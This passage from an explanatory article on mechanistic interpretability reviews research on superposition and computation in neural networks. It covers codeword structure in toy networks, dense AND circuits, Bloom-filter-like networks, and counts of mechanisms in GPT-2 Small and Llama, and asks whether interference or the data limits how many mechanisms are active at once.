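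Suppose the network can either compute one function exactly and miss another by 1, or miss both by 0.7. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 0.98 in the second, which is nearly the same. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.48, so spreading the error is much better by that measure.

The retrained network computed all 100 functions about equally well. Every exponent above 2 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect. They compared the network with several others:

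| Network | Fourth-power loss, relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 1 |
| Best hand-designed code | 1.12 |
| Simplified copy of the trained network | 1.13 |
| 50 functions exact, a constant offset for the others | about 26 |
| 50 functions exact, the others ignored | about 28 |
| Random network | about 56 |

In the trained network, each feature has a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons that it switches on. Each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features. A feature's weights are about 0.34 into the neurons of its codeword and about −0.02 into the others. The simplified copy keeps the codewords but replaces the individual weights with three numbers: one value inside the codewords, one outside them and a scale for the output.

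To test whether the codewords identify the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations that one feature produced to the neurons of another feature's codeword. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the network's largest output then belonged to the second feature.

These results fit the prediction that each mechanism uses few of the network's neurons. The codewords also resemble the groups of six in the construction by Linsefors and Bushnaq. But sharing neurons makes the output less accurate, because an active feature leaks into the outputs of inactive ones. The network reduces the leak by shrinking every output, so when only one feature is on, its output is about 19% too small.

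A feature in this network can also be on while its mechanism is idle. If the only non-zero feature is −0.8, each neuron in its codeword receives about −0.27 and stays at zero, while the other neurons receive 0.016 each. On average, two features are non-zero, but only one of them is positive and needs a non-zero output from its ReLU. The number of active functions still rises with the number of non-zero features, so we can't tell from this task whether the network has to limit active functions or non-zero features.

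The choice of loss matters in other small networks too. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, trained 400 networks with up to 400 neurons. They calculated the largest number of features that could be on at once with each feature still reliably detectable by a weighted sum and a threshold. The limit was one after training with squared error. After training with the fourth power of the error, it was about 4.5 in the narrowest networks and 10.5 in the widest, but the advantage over random directions fell from 42% to 18% as the width grew.

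### What one layer leaves out

The main capacity argument can't be tested on a network with one computing layer, because the noise that idle mechanisms pass on doesn't appear until the second layer. In the 100-function network, the features arrive without interference, and any errors go straight to the output rather than to another mechanism.

Braun and colleagues also trained a version with two layers of 25 neurons, but they used squared error and kept the residual connection. Each function needs only one ReLU, so the second layer doesn't have to use any results from the first. A proper test would need functions that take several steps to compute. The rotations take several steps, but their weights were hand-coded rather than learned. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim name deeper networks as a next step.

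### Dense weights and binary codes

The networks in Adam Newgas's *Compressed Computation* (2025) contradict the prediction that each mechanism uses few neurons. They compute the AND of every pair of inputs. Most had 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, with three inputs on at a time. The weights into each neuron took only two values, one positive and one negative, in a seemingly random pattern. Each neuron therefore responded to every input and contributed to every output.

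To see how this can work, take weights of 0.1 and −0.25 and a bias of 0.05. For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four groups according to the signs of their weights:

| Inputs on | Both weights positive | Only the first positive | Only the second positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
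| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last columns, subtracting the middle two and multiplying the result by four gives 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. Other active inputs add noise to each neuron, but the network averages over many neurons in each group.

Training found this kind of solution even when the network had 4,950 neurons, enough to give each AND its own. The networks' small size may be part of the reason. In the sparse design of Hänni and colleagues, each input connects to a fraction log²m/√d of the neurons, where m is the number of inputs and d the number of neurons. For 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, that fraction is 67%, so the design would not be sparse at this size. But size may not be the whole explanation. By Newgas's rough estimate, the mean square noise in the dense solution is proportional to s²/d, where s is the number of active inputs. The same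 method gives about s/√d for the sparse design, ignoring logarithmic factors. The dense solution should therefore have less noise even in very wide layers if few inputs are active.

The networks still needed the number of active inputs to be small. When ten or more were active, and especially when there were no more neurons than inputs, training often produced networks that added the two inputs and multiplied the sum by 0.4, which isn't an AND. So these experiments undercut the prediction about neurons per mechanism, at least for inputs without noise, but not the prediction that few mechanisms can be active at once.

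Language models learn to predict probabilities, not to minimize squared or fourth-power error. In *Neural networks learn bloom filters*, Gibson (2026) describes a small network that also learns to predict probabilities. Its input is a weighted mixture of a few tokens from a vocabulary much larger than its residual stream. It must assign equal probability to these tokens and zero probability to all others.

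The network learned something close to a Bloom filter, a standard data structure for testing whether an item belongs to a set. Each item has a small group of positions, and adding the item to the set marks all of them. An item passes the test if all its positions are marked. Members therefore always pass, and a non-member passes only if adding the members happened to mark all its positions.

In the trained network, the large weights pick out a group of positions for each token. The ReLU layer evens out the marks, so a position counts about equally whether one token or three marked it. On rare inputs, an extra token passed the test and received a similar share of the probability, as expected from a Bloom filter. Gibson can't yet explain all of the network's accuracy.

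Overlap between active tokens reduces mistakes in this design. Suppose there are 100 positions and 10,000 tokens, each with five random positions. Five active tokens with no overlap mark 25 positions, and about seven other tokens pass by mistake. If the five overlap and mark only 20 positions, about two others pass. Twenty active tokens with no overlap would mark every position, so every token would pass. The network therefore needs few active tokens, but their codes don't have to be far apart on each input.

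Gibson's network supports the idea that training can find sparse codes without a fourth-power loss. But the network only has to identify which tokens are present, so it is weak evidence about networks that run many different computations. Gibson points out that there is no evidence of Bloom filters in language models.

A network can also store more facts than it has neurons without using superposition. In *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models*, a network with six neurons learned to recognise the names of eight athletes. Some of its neurons each responded to several athletes and added evidence for a match, as in a superposition design. Others worked in pairs, using a different method in which each first name has its own score and the matching surname has the negative of that score. For example, "Babe" could score 1 and "Ruth" −1, while "Peyton" scores 2 and "Manning" −2. The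 scores add up to zero only for a correct pair, so two neurons, ReLU(sum) and ReLU(−sum), can detect any mismatch.

Two neurons can store any number of names this way, provided that no name belongs to two athletes and the weights are precise enough to keep the scores distinct. Their output doesn't identify the athlete for later layers, but the example shows that the number of facts a model stores is a poor guide to how many mechanisms it has.

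### How crowded language models are

In December 2025, Lucius Bushnaq described early results from decomposing the weights of models such as GPT-2 Small. The models rarely had more rank-one pieces than neurons in a layer. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons per layer, while a limit of about one mechanism per weight would allow roughly 2.4 million in each MLP matrix. The later decomposition of a four-layer language model also used fewer pieces than the model had neurons.

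Bushnaq expects wider models to have more mechanisms per neuron, but doubts that any current model comes close to the theoretical limit. The evidence is mixed. In another preliminary test, on one matrix of a tiny language model, Bushnaq found far more pieces in use than the matrix had rows or columns.

Individual neurons may also be better units of computation than many researchers assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B selects verb forms. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, it should assign a higher probability to "have" than to "has". They estimated how much each MLP neuron affected this choice, kept the most important neurons and set the others to their average activation.

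About 200 of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the preference, and removing them almost eliminated it. Similar numbers of sparse autoencoder features had the same effects. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because they measured each MLP's output after its second matrix had mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues found that using these outputs takes about 100 times as many units as using the neurons directly.

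The result fits the prediction that each mechanism uses few neurons. It would fit a network without superposition equally well, since each mechanism there would have its own neurons. Distinguishing the two cases would require checking whether the 200 neurons also serve unrelated mechanisms. The figure of 200 also understates how much of the model is active, because the test measured only the choice between two verb forms, and the neurons it set to their average values still supplied whatever the test sentences had in common.

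### If capacity isn't scarce

If Bushnaq's early count for GPT-2 Small is right, any sparsity in its mechanisms may have a cause other than interference. A layer with 3,072 neurons and 3,000 mechanisms that need one neuron each can give each mechanism its own neuron, so the capacity argument doesn't limit how many are active at once.

The structure of the data could explain why a trained network uses few mechanisms per input. A text about chess rarely requires facts about novelists, however much capacity the network has. If each of the 3,000 mechanisms is useful on 1% of texts, about 30 are active at a time, with or without superposition.

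One could test the two explanations by training wider networks on the same data. If interference limits how many mechanisms run at once, a wider layer should allow more. If the data limits the number, it should stay about the same, unless the wider network also learns new mechanisms.

### When overlap helps

The capacity argument also treats interference as random noise. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that interference can be useful when features are correlated.

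Suppose a network has a feature for each month, and the features follow the seasons, so that each one's deviation from its average is a point on the same cosine wave. The pattern depends on only two numbers, the height of the wave and the time of its peak, so two dimensions can hold it. If the features' twelve directions are spaced evenly around a circle, each with a squared length of 1/6, then when a later layer reads the January feature, January itself supplies one-sixth of the correct value and interference from the other eleven months supplies the other five-sixths.

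This arrangement also uses smaller weights. The squared lengths of the twelve directions add up to 2, compared with 12 if each had length one. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours it.

Prieto and colleagues found similar arrangements in networks that compressed and reconstructed lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. When the networks compressed a 10,000-word vocabulary into 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. The months formed a circle, and "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas". A ReLU still had to remove the interference that didn't help reconstruction.

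Dense features therefore need fewer dimensions when they are correlated. Independent dense features need nearly one dimension each, but 2,000 that are correlated strongly enough could fit into 1,000 dimensions with almost no loss.

Real language models don't seem to arrange their features like random directions either. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 released weight matrices, most of them from sparse autoencoders. In all of them, even the best linear read-out produced more interference than it would with random directions, by up to 20%. Autoencoders trained on a model with random weights showed almost none of this excess, so the excess comes from what the models learned. This is consistent with related features sharing directions, but the measurement doesn't show whether the extra overlap is useful.

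All of this concerns storage. Idle mechanisms would help computation in the same way only if their stray outputs resembled the output the active mechanism should produce. This may happen when mechanisms are closely related, but then their results aren't independent, and they might count as one mechanism of lower rank, as the twelve months reduce to two numbers. Bushnaq argues that networks can't make interference between mechanisms helpful in general, and that if they did, superposition would probably be the wrong description of them. Helpful interference also becomes harmful when an input breaks the usual pattern, as when a text mentions December but has nothing to do with Christmas.

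### What could still limit active mechanisms

A network can be far below its maximum capacity and still be too crowded for many mechanisms to run at once. The 5,000 mechanisms in the earlier chess example were only 2% of the maximum possible with five active, but with 1,000 active the noise nearly matched the signal. This crowding depends on whether the mechanisms would need more neurons than the layer has if each had its own. GPT-2 Small may not reach that point, but a wider model with more mechanisms per neuron could.

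Even below that point, training may not give each mechanism its own neurons. Newgas's networks spread every AND over all their neurons when they had enough neurons to keep the ANDs separate. If language models do the same, their mechanisms could interfere even when there are enough neurons to keep them separate.

Mechanisms also share the residual stream. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 MLP neurons across its 12 layers, all writing to the same 768 dimensions. Suppose each of the 3,072 neurons in one layer carries its own mechanism and produces an independent result. If all the results were equally strong and present on every input, a linear read-out would lose at least 75% of their variance. Most of these mechanisms would therefore have to produce nothing on a typical input, even though no two share a neuron.

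This is a limit on storage, so it's less strict than the limit on computation, and it applies only to results that later layers need to tell apart. It still restricts how many mechanisms can deliver separate results at once, but the features they read can be dense.

Decomposition methods can use sparsity whatever its cause, and, as Bushnaq points out, a small total number of mechanisms would make models easier to understand. The cause matters more for unusual inputs, such as a text that combines chess, French and animal allergies. If the data alone keeps mechanisms idle, this text could activate far more of them than usual without harm, but if interference limits how many can be active at once, it should make the model's outputs less accurate.
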